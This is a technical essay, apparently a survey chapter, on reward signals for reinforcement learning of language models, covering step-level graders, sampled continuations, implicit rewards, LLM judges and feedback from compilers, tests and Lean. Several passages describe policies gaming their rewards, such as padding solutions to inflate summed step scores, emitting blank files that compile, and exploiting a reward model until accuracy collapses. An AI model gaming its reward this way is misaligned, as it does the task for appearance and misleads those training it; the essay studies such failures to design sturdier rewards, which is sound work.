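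Mixed groups still pull the policy towards correct answers, which may be why HERO remained stable. When the reward model was used alone, training on hard-to-check problems eventually reduced accuracy on one benchmark from about 75% to almost zero, even as the reward kept rising. Leaving out the division prevented the collapse in the Dark Room study, and it would let the bands limit the reward model in all-fail groups too.

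## The case for learned models that grade steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an answer, so it could reinforce the good steps in a failed rollout and rank failed rollouts by how much of the work they got right. DeepSeek dropped PRMs from R1's training, partly because good step labels were hard to get. Developers produce step scores in several ways, and the scores don't all measure the same thing.

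One short solution shows the differences. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use this problem to illustrate their labelling screen: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so what is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a policy writes:

1. Let the numerator be x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. Since x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, we have 5x = 2(3x − 7).
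3. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
4. So x = 7.

Step 3 is wrong, because the bracket expands to 6x − 14. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. In the example, a labeller would mark steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative. Step 4 would get no label, because the training labels stopped at the first mistake. The team collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It favoured wrong solutions that its current grader rated highly, since each exposed an error in the grader. It then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict whether each step was correct.

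A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the step grader picked the one it scored as most likely to be free of mistakes. Its picks were right for 78% of the problems. A grader trained only on whether final answers were right did clearly worse than the step grader and slightly better than a majority vote.

The comparison between the large step grader and the outcome grader was uneven because they learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large step grader instead of people to label them. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large step grader chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader.

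These results don't show that step scores make a good reward, because Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. A grader can choose well among ordinary answers and still fail once a policy learns to exploit it. The advantage of step labels may also depend on how hard the problems are. Lightman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, in which step labels and outcome labels led to similar final accuracy.

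### Estimates from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and a policy that keeps changing needs new ones. Math-Shepherd, a grader from 2023, replaced human labelers with sampling. The software cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and records the share of continuations that reach the right answer. That share is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. Sampling this way is easy with text because the software can return to any point in a solution by feeding the partial text back to the model.

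Suppose the policy solves the example problem in 6 of 10 attempts from the beginning, 7 of 10 from the end of step 1, and 9 of 10 from the end of step 2. After the faulty step 3, it succeeds in only 2 of 10, by checking its answer, finding that 7/14 is not 2/5, and going back. After step 4, the solution is finished and wrong, so the value is zero.

Developers can use success rates estimated from sampled continuations to train a grader, as Math-Shepherd did, or use them directly. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses them directly, without a learned grader. It samples nine continuations for every step of every training rollout. The advantage of a step is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, and all the tokens in the step share that advantage.

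Rewarding each step by the change in success rate avoids giving it credit for the steps before it. The four steps in the example get +0.1, +0.2, −0.7 and −0.2. A pointless remark after step 2 would get 0, whereas it would get 0.9 if the reward were the success rate itself.

### Progress as another model would make it

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) also rewards the change in the chance of success, but argues that a separate model, called the prover, should make the attempts. If the policy made the attempts itself, the changes would be estimates of its ordinary advantages, so the average update would be the same as with the outcome reward, but with less noise. A policy that never solves a problem would also get a success rate of zero after every step, so it would still learn nothing from that problem.

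If a prover sometimes solves problems that the policy can't, its success rate can distinguish good openings from bad ones even when the policy's own attempts all fail. A weaker prover may help too. A strong policy that checks its work might recover from a mistake in step 3 nearly every time, so its own success rate would barely change, while the success rate of a weak prover that never checks might drop from 70% to zero. This may be why *Rewarding Progress* found that weak provers can substantially improve stronger policies. A prover that always fails or always succeeds would be useless, because its success rate would be the same after every step.

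A prover can change the average update only if each step receives just its own change in success rate. If the software instead adds up the changes through the end of the rollout, the prover's estimates cancel, leaving only a baseline, as with the potentials discussed earlier. Without that cancellation, the policy might learn to write steps that suit the prover better than the policy itself.

*Rewarding Progress* reports that graders trained this way were more than 8% more accurate than outcome graders, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with compute, when used to guide a search for answers.

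### Step rewards learned from final answers

A grader can also learn step scores from outcomes alone, without any continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed how, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a training method called PRIME on the idea. The grader is itself a language model, and the reward for a token compares its probability under the grader with its probability under a fixed reference model:

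r(yₜ) = β · log( π_φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here π_φ is the grader, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the scale. The token rewards add up to a score r(y) for the whole answer, and training fits that score to the verifier's result:

loss = −log σ(r(y)) if the answer is right, and −log(1 − σ(r(y))) if it is wrong

The function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) turns the score into a probability. Nobody labels individual steps, but if answers containing "6x − 7" keep failing, the grader can reduce its loss by making that 7 less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the 7 in step 3 a probability of 0.30 and the trained grader gives it 0.06. With β = 0.1, the token's reward is 0.1 × ln(0.06/0.30), or about −0.16. Tokens that are about as common in right answers as in wrong ones get rewards near zero.

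The approach resembles the method of Jia and colleagues, which fits step rewards so that they add up to the recorded totals. It has a similar weakness. If two steps nearly always occur together, the outcomes can't show which one caused a failure.

PRIME samples four answers to each problem, checks them, and drops the problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The grader then scores every token, and PRIME updates both the grader and the policy. The grader starts as a copy of the reference model, so every reward is zero at first. This worked better than starting with a grader trained on 500,000 extra examples. Updating the grader throughout training was important because a frozen grader became less accurate as the policy changed.

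### Judges that read or test each step

The remaining approach is to have a language model judge the steps. A judge can use information that isn't in the solution. In the example, it could substitute 7 into the original fraction and find that the answer fails.

This matters most for agents, whose steps act on files and programs. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested existing step graders on data analysis and found two kinds of error. In one case, an agent's code ran without errors and the agent reported drawing a 5.5 km buffer zone on a map, but the zone was missing from the image. The grader marked the step correct. In another, the agent guessed a column name, got an error message and had to look at the data. Existing graders tended to give such steps low scores even when the agent went on to reach the right answer.

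DataPRM, a judge with 4 billion parameters, writes and runs code to inspect the results of a step. It then gives 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct from the feedback, and 0 for an error that it can't recover from. A larger language model labelled the 7,000 or so training examples. In 100 manual checks, the larger model's labels were right 86% of the time.

A judge can also estimate how close an agent is to finishing. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate a partial run on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each. On command-line tasks, the rank correlation between a step's position and its score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose at every step. Failed runs may make some progress, and a rank correlation ignores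 the size of each rise. Still, the small difference suggests that the score partly reflects how long the agent has been working.

With hypothetical numbers, the five approaches might score the example like this:

| Source of score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | Positive | Positive | Negative | None |
| Success rate of continuations | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
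| Progress | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward | About 0 | About 0 | −0.16 | About 0 |
| Judge's score (0, 0.5 or 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They agree about step 3 but not about step 4. Step 4 is logically correct, but it is a small mistake in solving the problem because it ends the solution without a check that might have led to a correction. The judge's zero reflects the wrong answer, and a different prompt might have produced a 1.

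### Labels that are wrong

A wrong step can still lead to a right answer. Step 3 is wrong, but a fifth of the continuations from it recover and reach the right answer. A developer who wants yes-or-no labels might call a step good if any continuation succeeds. With ten continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so step 3 would usually be labeled good. A stricter threshold would catch this mistake, but it would also reject correct steps on problems that the policy rarely solves. Mistakes become harder to detect as policies get better at correcting themselves, because each mistake then lowers the success rate less.

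The estimate of 0.2 correctly describes the policy's chance of success, which is what VinePPO uses. It becomes a wrong label only when it is used to train a grader to measure correctness.

Sampling adds another kind of noise. With nine continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.17. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so a single estimate often reflects luck more than the step's effect. When the estimates are used directly in the update, these errors average out over many rollouts. A grader trained on the estimates can also average out luck, but it can't average out the mislabelling of mistakes that the policy usually recovers from.

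Labels taken from the final answer have the opposite fault. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several methods that avoid step labels, including *FreePRM* (2025), which derives provisional labels from whether the final answer is right. In the example, that would count against steps 1 and 2, which are correct. In other solutions, it would reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Lightman and colleagues measured the effect of that second error by training outcome graders on identical solutions with different labels. Graders trained on labels from the large step grader, which could mark down right answers reached by faulty reasoning, did noticeably better than those trained on labels from checking final answers.

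Human and judge labels might also generalize better than Monte Carlo labels, because they describe the step itself, while a Monte Carlo label depends on how well one model recovers from mistakes. The evidence is only indirect. Lightman and colleagues' grader, trained on human labels, kept its lead on new exams. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no improvement from adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its outcome-trained grader. When Qiu and colleagues used the Math-Shepherd grader to choose among data-analysis answers, its success rate fell from 32% with four candidates to 28% with 16, while a majority vote reached 38%. But five other graders built for mathematics or general reasoning scored between 24% and 34% with 16 candidates, so the change of subject seems to have hurt all six, whatever their training labels.

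### Turning step scores into an update

Methods differ in how they use step scores in the update. VinePPO uses a step's score as the advantage for that step alone, while the step-level version of GRPO also adds the normalized scores of all later steps. Other methods first combine the scores into one reward for the rollout.

Adding up the scores is risky if each one measures correctness, because every acceptable step then increases the total reward. Suppose a grader gives the steps of the incorrect example solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives each step of a correct four-step solution 0.9. The policy could add three harmless sentences to the incorrect solution, such as restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.9. This would raise its total from 2.0 to 4.7, above the correct solution's 3.6.

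| Way of combining scores | Wrong solution | Wrong solution with padding | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution above the correct one. Taking the mean reduces the benefit of padding but doesn't remove it. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions, falls slightly with every extra step, so it also penalizes long correct solutions. The minimum changes only if a new step scores lower than all the others, so padding can't raise it.

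Summing step scores also makes a grader's mistakes more harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that summing accumulates errors and lets a policy exploit any step that gets an undeserved high score. If the lowest step score is used instead, an undeserved high score matters only when the worst step receives it. But one undeserved low score gives the whole solution a low score, so a grader that treats every error message as a failure would punish agents for exploring.

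Summing step rewards doesn't always reward padding. If each step's reward is the change in estimated success rate, the rewards add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, so a sentence that leaves the estimate unchanged adds nothing to the total. The GRPO version of PRIME subtracts the group's average reward per token before summing, so a token with an average reward also adds nothing.

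### What step scores have added to training

VinePPO provides the clearest test of assigning credit to individual steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network for its estimates. Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used 64 training rollouts per question, with the same settings, which they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO also generated continuations in addition to these rollouts, so it produced much more text.

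VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On the same hardware, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one, even though each update took longer.

The experiment also showed why PPO's learned estimates had helped so little. Given five possible next steps, PPO's value network picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training, while the estimates from continuations identified it far more reliably. Better credit for steps can therefore improve training, but the experiment doesn't show that a learned model can supply it.

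PRIME is evidence that a learned model can help. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps with and without PRIME's implicit rewards. The baseline used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0 with PRIME and 36.9 without. When GRPO replaced RLOO, the scores were 37.8 and 36.1. The number of training steps was equal, but each step took 28% longer with PRIME. The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is over the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes any gain from the outcome reward alone.

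The RLOO gain persisted with more training. It was 3.7 points in runs of 800 steps and 4.4 points with 16 rollouts per problem instead of four. Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. After 96 steps, the two had almost the same accuracy, 18.8% and 18.4%, but PRIME had taken about an eleventh of the time.

It is less certain that PRIME's gain comes from judging steps. Let vₜ be the sum of the token rewards before token t, v_T their sum over the whole answer, and R the verifier's result. In their simplest algorithm, Cui and colleagues tried the grader in two roles:

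- as a baseline: Aₜ = R − vₜ
- as a reward: Aₜ = R + v_T − vₜ

The reward version did clearly better in training, and scored 37.8 on the tests, compared with 36.6 for the baseline version and 36.0 for the outcome reward alone. The two formulas differ only by v_T, the grader's score for the whole answer, which is the same for every token in a rollout. So part of PRIME's benefit may come from grading whole answers more finely, as the reward models in the previous section do. A run with R + v_T alone would help test this. Because of the extra term, the potential theorem also doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same, although Cui and colleagues describe their rewards as potential-based shaping.

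DataPRM's result has a similar explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using a reward that was half the outcome and half the average of the judge's step scores. The model reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, beating the same model trained on outcomes alone. The step scores make the reward finer-grained, so it can distinguish between failed rollouts. But because the scores are averaged, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the reward doesn't identify which step was wrong.

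When the judge and the verifier disagree about the last step, the formula replaces the judge's score with the verifier's result. With pass-or-fail outcomes and T steps, a correct rollout therefore scores at least 0.5 + 0.5/T and a wrong one at most 0.5 − 0.5/T. As with HERO's bands, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one. The outcome-only model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its attempts had become less varied. The model trained with step scores kept more variety and continued to improve, which fits the earlier evidence that extra grades help by creating differences within groups.

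Kwok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs and keeping the settings and random seeds the same. They added a small reward for the quality of the reasoning, partly to distinguish between answers in groups where every answer was wrong. With the added reward, the model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer updates. Here too the judge scored whole solutions, and the comparison didn't count the judge's computation.

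Kwok and colleagues scored individual steps in a robot task by adding the judge's estimate of progress to the reward at each step. With this addition, the robot reached the same success rates with 1.8 times fewer steps in the simulator, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. By default, the extra reward applied only to successful rollouts, so it didn't refine the credit for steps in failed ones. They leave step rewards for language agents on long tasks to future work.

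## The case for feedback from compilers, tests and proof checkers

A learned grader has to estimate whether a step was right. For code and formal proofs, existing tools can determine part of this. A compiler can report that line 7 uses a name the program never defines, and a test runner can report which 6 of 20 tests failed. These tools normally return the same report for the same program. A pass-or-fail reward discards nearly all the information in these reports.

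Supporters of environment feedback want to train on it because it requires no human labels or second language model. Zhang (2025) argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* that compilers and type checkers already compute the supervision that coding agents lack, but present it in forms designed for human programmers.

### One program, five checks

Suppose a policy has to write a Java function that returns the average of a list of whole numbers. The function should add the numbers up in a variable called total and divide by how many there are. The table gives one mistake for each stage of checking, and each mistake gets past all the earlier stages.

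| Stage | Mistake | Report | What the stage can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A missing semicolon | The line, and the symbol that should be there | Whether the names in the program exist |
| Type checking | A call to a function that Java lists of this kind don't have | The line and the unknown name | Whether each variable has a value when the program uses it |
| Compiling | The program never sets total to zero | The variable may have no value | What happens with real input |
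| Running | No check for an empty list | Division by zero, and the line where it happened | Whether the output is right |
| Testing | Whole-number division, which drops the fraction | For 1, 2, 3 and 4, expected 2.5 but got 2 | Whether the program works on inputs that no test covers |

A test with 2 and 4 would have missed the last mistake, because their average is a whole number. With all five mistakes fixed, the function can still be wrong in a way that tests with small numbers won't reveal. If both numbers are two billion, their sum is too large for an ordinary Java integer, and the function returns −147,483,648.

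Some languages, such as Python, report an undefined name only when execution reaches that line, unless the developer runs a separate type checker first. Running a policy's programs also requires some protection. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs code in eight languages inside isolated containers, with limits on memory, time and the number of processes.

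### Turning reports into a score

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, turned these reports into a scale that later projects copied:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1 |
| It compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1 |

CodeRL scored each sampled program by subtracting the reward for the policy's most likely program from the sampled program's reward. Programs that didn't compile got a reward of −1, and programs that ran but failed a test got −0.3. If the most likely program didn't compile, a sampled program that ran but failed a test scored −0.3 − (−1) = +0.7. The policy could therefore learn from a program that was wrong but better than its usual attempt.

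To spread the credit over tokens, Le and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four results a program would get. They multiplied each token's update by the probability that the critic assigned to the actual result at that point. If a stray bracket caused a compile error and this probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 there, the bracket would count nine times as much as the token before it. Later tokens would probably count heavily too, since the critic would still assign a high probability to a compile error.

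The resulting 770-million-parameter model solved 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, in one attempt. About half of that came from a procedure that repaired and resampled programs at test time. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the released model without this procedure, and it solved 1.30%.

With GRPO, the scale can rank programs in a group where none passes. If one of eight programs doesn't compile, two crash and five fail a test, their advantages are −2.24, −0.57 and +0.68 respectively, so the model learns to write code that runs. But once all eight programs run and fail, they all get −0.3, so their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) similarly argues that the rewards in this line of research remain sparse.

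Such ties are probably common. In the test runs that *SecureCodeRL* analysed, about 60% of failures were wrong output and 25% were no output at all. CodeRL's scale gives both −0.3, while the staged score described earlier gives them different values. The evidence that this helps is very weak. Only one trained version passed any test, and it did so on one of 20 problems. The study also didn't compare the staged score with a pass-or-fail reward.

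### When blank output compiles

If a task has no tests, a developer can still reward compilation. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this, giving +1 to a program that compiles and −1 to one that doesn't.

In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already tried a reward for code that compiles, in a system called CompCoder. They found that reinforcement learning was good at exploiting a loophole in this reward. A file containing only spaces compiles, and when the task was to complete a program whose first part already compiled, the policy could get the reward without adding anything useful.

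They made two changes. They counted output made up only of whitespace as a failure, and they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

r − β log( π(t | s) / ρ(t | s) )

Here s is the input, t is the output, π is the policy, ρ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model would write a blank file once in a million attempts, and the policy now does so half the time. The logarithm is about 13.1, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.31 and the blank file's reward is −0.31 instead of +1. The penalty discourages any output that the original model would almost never have written, including loopholes that nobody has noticed, but also good programs.

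When a model had to complete the last 25 tokens of a Python function, reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that compiled from 47% to 76%. The full system, which also learned to predict which of its programs would compile and chose among them, reached 94%. The completions were no closer to the original code than before, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the programs worked.

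### Checking code without running it

Modern static checkers, which analyse a program without running it, find more than syntax errors. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared them with tests as the only reward for GRPO, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks, before training and after training with each reward:

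| Model | HumanEval: before | Static checks | Tests | LiveCodeBench: before | Static checks | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checks are a strong alternative to tests. Static checks also cut training time by up to half for the first two models. But many of the gaps are tiny. Seed-Coder's gain from static checks amounts to one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The tests produced little improvement in these runs, so matching them doesn't show that static checks could replace tests in a run where tests improve the model a lot.

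The last two models in the table are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill in many positions at a time instead of writing from left to right. They were much more sensitive to the reward. Rewarding DiffuCoder only for valid syntax lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%, and adding a format reward to the test reward lowered it to 47.6%. When training introduced rewards for format, syntax, static checks and tests one after another, waiting for the model to do well before the next, the score stayed near its starting level.

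The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution wherever tests exist, and using other signals only for shaping. One method it describes rewards good reasoning only if the code passes the tests, so the extra reward can't favour a well-argued but wrong program.

### Errors by line and by edit

Compilers and crash reports usually name a line. Liu and colleagues used this to penalize only that line. Their method treats errors in Python programs in three ways:

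- For errors such as an undefined name or an index out of range, it penalizes the tokens on the reported line.
- For timeouts and runaway recursion, it penalizes the whole program, because the fault probably lies in the general approach.
- For bad indentation and unclosed triple quotes, it applies no line penalty, because the report doesn't locate the cause reliably.

The method scales the penalty so that its total doesn't depend on the length of the faulty line. In a 200-token program, a faulty line of 10 tokens gets a penalty of 6 per token, the same total as a penalty of 0.3 on every token in the program.

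The line reported in an error may not contain the mistake. In the Java example, an empty list crashes the program at the division, but the mistake is the missing check above it. Penalizing the reported line would make a correct division less likely. The text of the error message can help a model work out the real cause, but a numerical penalty doesn't contain that information.

Liu and colleagues also added a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed). They tested the parts of their method on APPS by adding them one at a time:

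| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Plus CodeRL's scale | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Plus line penalties | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Plus share of tests passed | 1.45% | 19.92% |

Every addition helped, but only slightly. The trained models wrote programs that crashed less often, but many of the programs that no longer crashed gave wrong answers. This is to be expected, since error reports are better for locating crashes than flaws in an algorithm.

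For agents that edit existing code, Zhang proposes rewarding the change in diagnostics, the errors and warnings that the tools report, after each step:

r = w_D(D_before − D_after) + w_S(S_after − S_before) + w_A(A_after − A_before) − w_E E

D is the number of diagnostics. S indicates whether an edit has passed its safety checks, and A is the tool's confidence that it has found the right piece of code. E is 1 if the tool reports an error, such as a conflict between edits. In Zhang's example, an agent renames a function, which reduces the diagnostics from 5 to 2, raises S from 0 to 1 and raises A from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

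Apart from the penalty for tool errors, this is a potential-based bonus. An agent that introduces three errors and then removes them earns −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so it gains nothing by creating errors to fix. It could still earn 2.5 by deleting a passage with five errors, even if the task required that passage. Setting the final potential to zero would cancel that gain, along with the gain from real repairs. Zhang defines the reward and proves some of its properties but reports no training run, so it is still unknown whether agents learn better with it.

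### Credit for some of the tests

The most obvious way to make test feedback denser is to reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* gives this idea its most careful trial. It trained three models for 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. One model also went through the experiment with RLOO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

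| Model and method | 1 attempt: pass-or-fail | 1 attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: pass-or-fail | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, partial credit and pass-or-fail rewards gave about the same results, except for Qwen3-4B, which did worse with partial credit. With 16 attempts, partial credit did worse in all four comparisons. Switching from partial credit to pass-or-fail after a third of training gave almost the same result as using pass-or-fail throughout. Partial credit gave a smaller early speed-up under RLOO than under GRPO, probably because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

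Among groups with any difference in reward, 78% had at least three different scores, but partial rewards could favour programs with an unworkable approach. In one task, the program has to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests, then ran out of time because the product became enormous. Partial credit reinforced this program and penalized another that was closer to a workable solution but had a bug and passed fewer tests.

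To see how common this was, the researchers took 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed, and found a correct program for each. They then made one small update with partial credit, which on average hardly made the correct program more likely. They also had a language model compare the failed programs with the correct one. On 57% of the problems, the update favoured at least one program with an unhelpful approach and penalized at least one that needed only a small repair.

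This is good evidence that the updates often conflict, though it may exaggerate the problem. A task can have several correct solutions, and an update that doesn't favour the chosen one may favour another. In addition, the same model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the correct programs and judged the failed ones.

Weighting hard tests more heavily doesn't always solve the problem. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. If an easy test is worth 0.15 and a hard one 0.67, A still scores higher, by 13.5 to about 10.9, because there are so many easy tests. The paper corrects for this by dividing each test's weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, which gives A about 0.14 and B about 0.41.

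*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found the opposite of the pass-rate study. Its dense reward, which rises in steps, beat a sparse one on LiveCodeBench with several sets of training tests. This may be partly because some tests are wrong. If one of 20 tests expects the wrong output, a correct program gets zero from a pass-or-fail reward but 0.95 from a reward equal to the share of tests passed. If so, partial credit would help most when the tests are unreliable, and developers could get some of that benefit by removing bad tests.

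### Credit for parts of the final check

The tests for a program usually run the same algorithm on different inputs. The final check of an agent's work often combines separate requirements, such as the colour, size and price of a purchase. VICT, the method from Li and colleagues described earlier, links these parts to the agent's actions. Once a developer has split the verifier into separate checks, the method works as follows:

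1. The software records which actions changed, revealed or finalized the facts behind each check.
2. In a successful rollout, it looks for a small set of checks whose failure would have lowered the final score. In a failed rollout, it looks for a set whose repair would have raised it.
3. It adds a limited correction to the advantages of the actions linked to those checks. If it can't establish a link, it leaves the advantage alone.

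Suppose an agent buys a blue jacket in the right size and within budget, after first opening the wrong product page. The clicks that select the colour and size, and the final purchase, can get extra credit, while opening the wrong page gets only the ordinary advantage of a successful rollout.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of using the same checks with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives success rates:

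| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Checks linked to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Direct reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The poor result with random links shows that which actions get the credit matters. But directly rewarding each check already produced about two-thirds of VICT's gain over GRPO. Partial credit worked much better here than for code, probably because finding the right colour or staying within budget is progress towards the right purchase. Passing most of a program's tests may mean only that a bad algorithm can handle small inputs.

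Connecting VICT to a new environment took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work. Training took 12 to 17% longer on these two benchmarks. The method also needs a verifier with parts that a developer can inspect.

### Repositories and GPU kernels

In a repository task, an agent gets a bug report and a codebase with many files. The final check normally runs the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that already passed and must keep passing. The simplest reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Pu and colleagues gained 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified by combining this kind of reward with larger groups.

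Rewarding the share of tests passed would work badly here. If 3 tests fail because of the bug and 197 already pass, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.985. One that fixes the bug but breaks 10 other tests scores 0.95. A developer who wants partial credit therefore has to score the tests that initially failed separately from those that already passed.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* notes that some projects reward similarity to the programmer's original fix instead of running the tests. This gives nearly every attempt a different score, but a correct fix written another way may score badly. Le and colleagues rejected text similarity as a reward for this reason, citing evidence that it correlates poorly with whether code works.

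GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors, must be correct and should also be fast. A natural reward is zero for wrong output and otherwise the speed-up over a reference program. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds, a correct kernel that takes 8 gets 1.25 and one that takes 5 gets 2. Wrong output must get zero because otherwise a kernel could earn the highest reward by skipping the calculation.

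Rewarding speed makes the reward dense in a group where every kernel is correct, and where a pass-or-fail reward would provide no training signal, but it doesn't help when every kernel is wrong. GRPO can also give a trivial difference in score as much weight as a real success, so random variation in timing could distort training when all the kernels are about equally fast. Timing each kernel several times, or ignoring differences too small to measure reliably, would reduce this problem.

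### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A complete proof that Lean accepts gives a much stronger guarantee than a set of passed tests, because it covers every case of the statement. The usual outcome reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. The training software also has to reject proofs containing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning so that people can leave gaps while they work.

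Lean can also give feedback on each step of a proof. A proof usually consists of commands called tactics, and after each one Lean reports either an error or the goals that remain. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a first tactic might split the proof into two cases, n even and n odd, which leaves two goals. Proving the even case leaves one goal, and proving the odd case finishes the proof.

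This feedback shows exactly whether a step is allowed, but not whether it helps. To prove "A or B", a policy may choose to prove A. Lean accepts this step even if only B is true, in which case the proof can no longer succeed. The number of remaining goals isn't a reliable guide either, since the useful first step in the example raised it from one to two.

A developer could rank failed proofs by how many steps Lean accepted before the first error. This would provide a training signal when every proof in a group fails, but it would also reward padding, because a policy could restate facts it already had and Lean would accept every line. Adding up a learned grader's scores can also reward padding.

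Lean's reports might be more useful for comparing steps. Two proofs with the same remaining goal and the same available assumptions are in the same position, even if their earlier steps differ. The software could sample continuations from that position, as VinePPO does with ordinary text. Lean would check every continuation, so a convincing but invalid proof would receive no reward.

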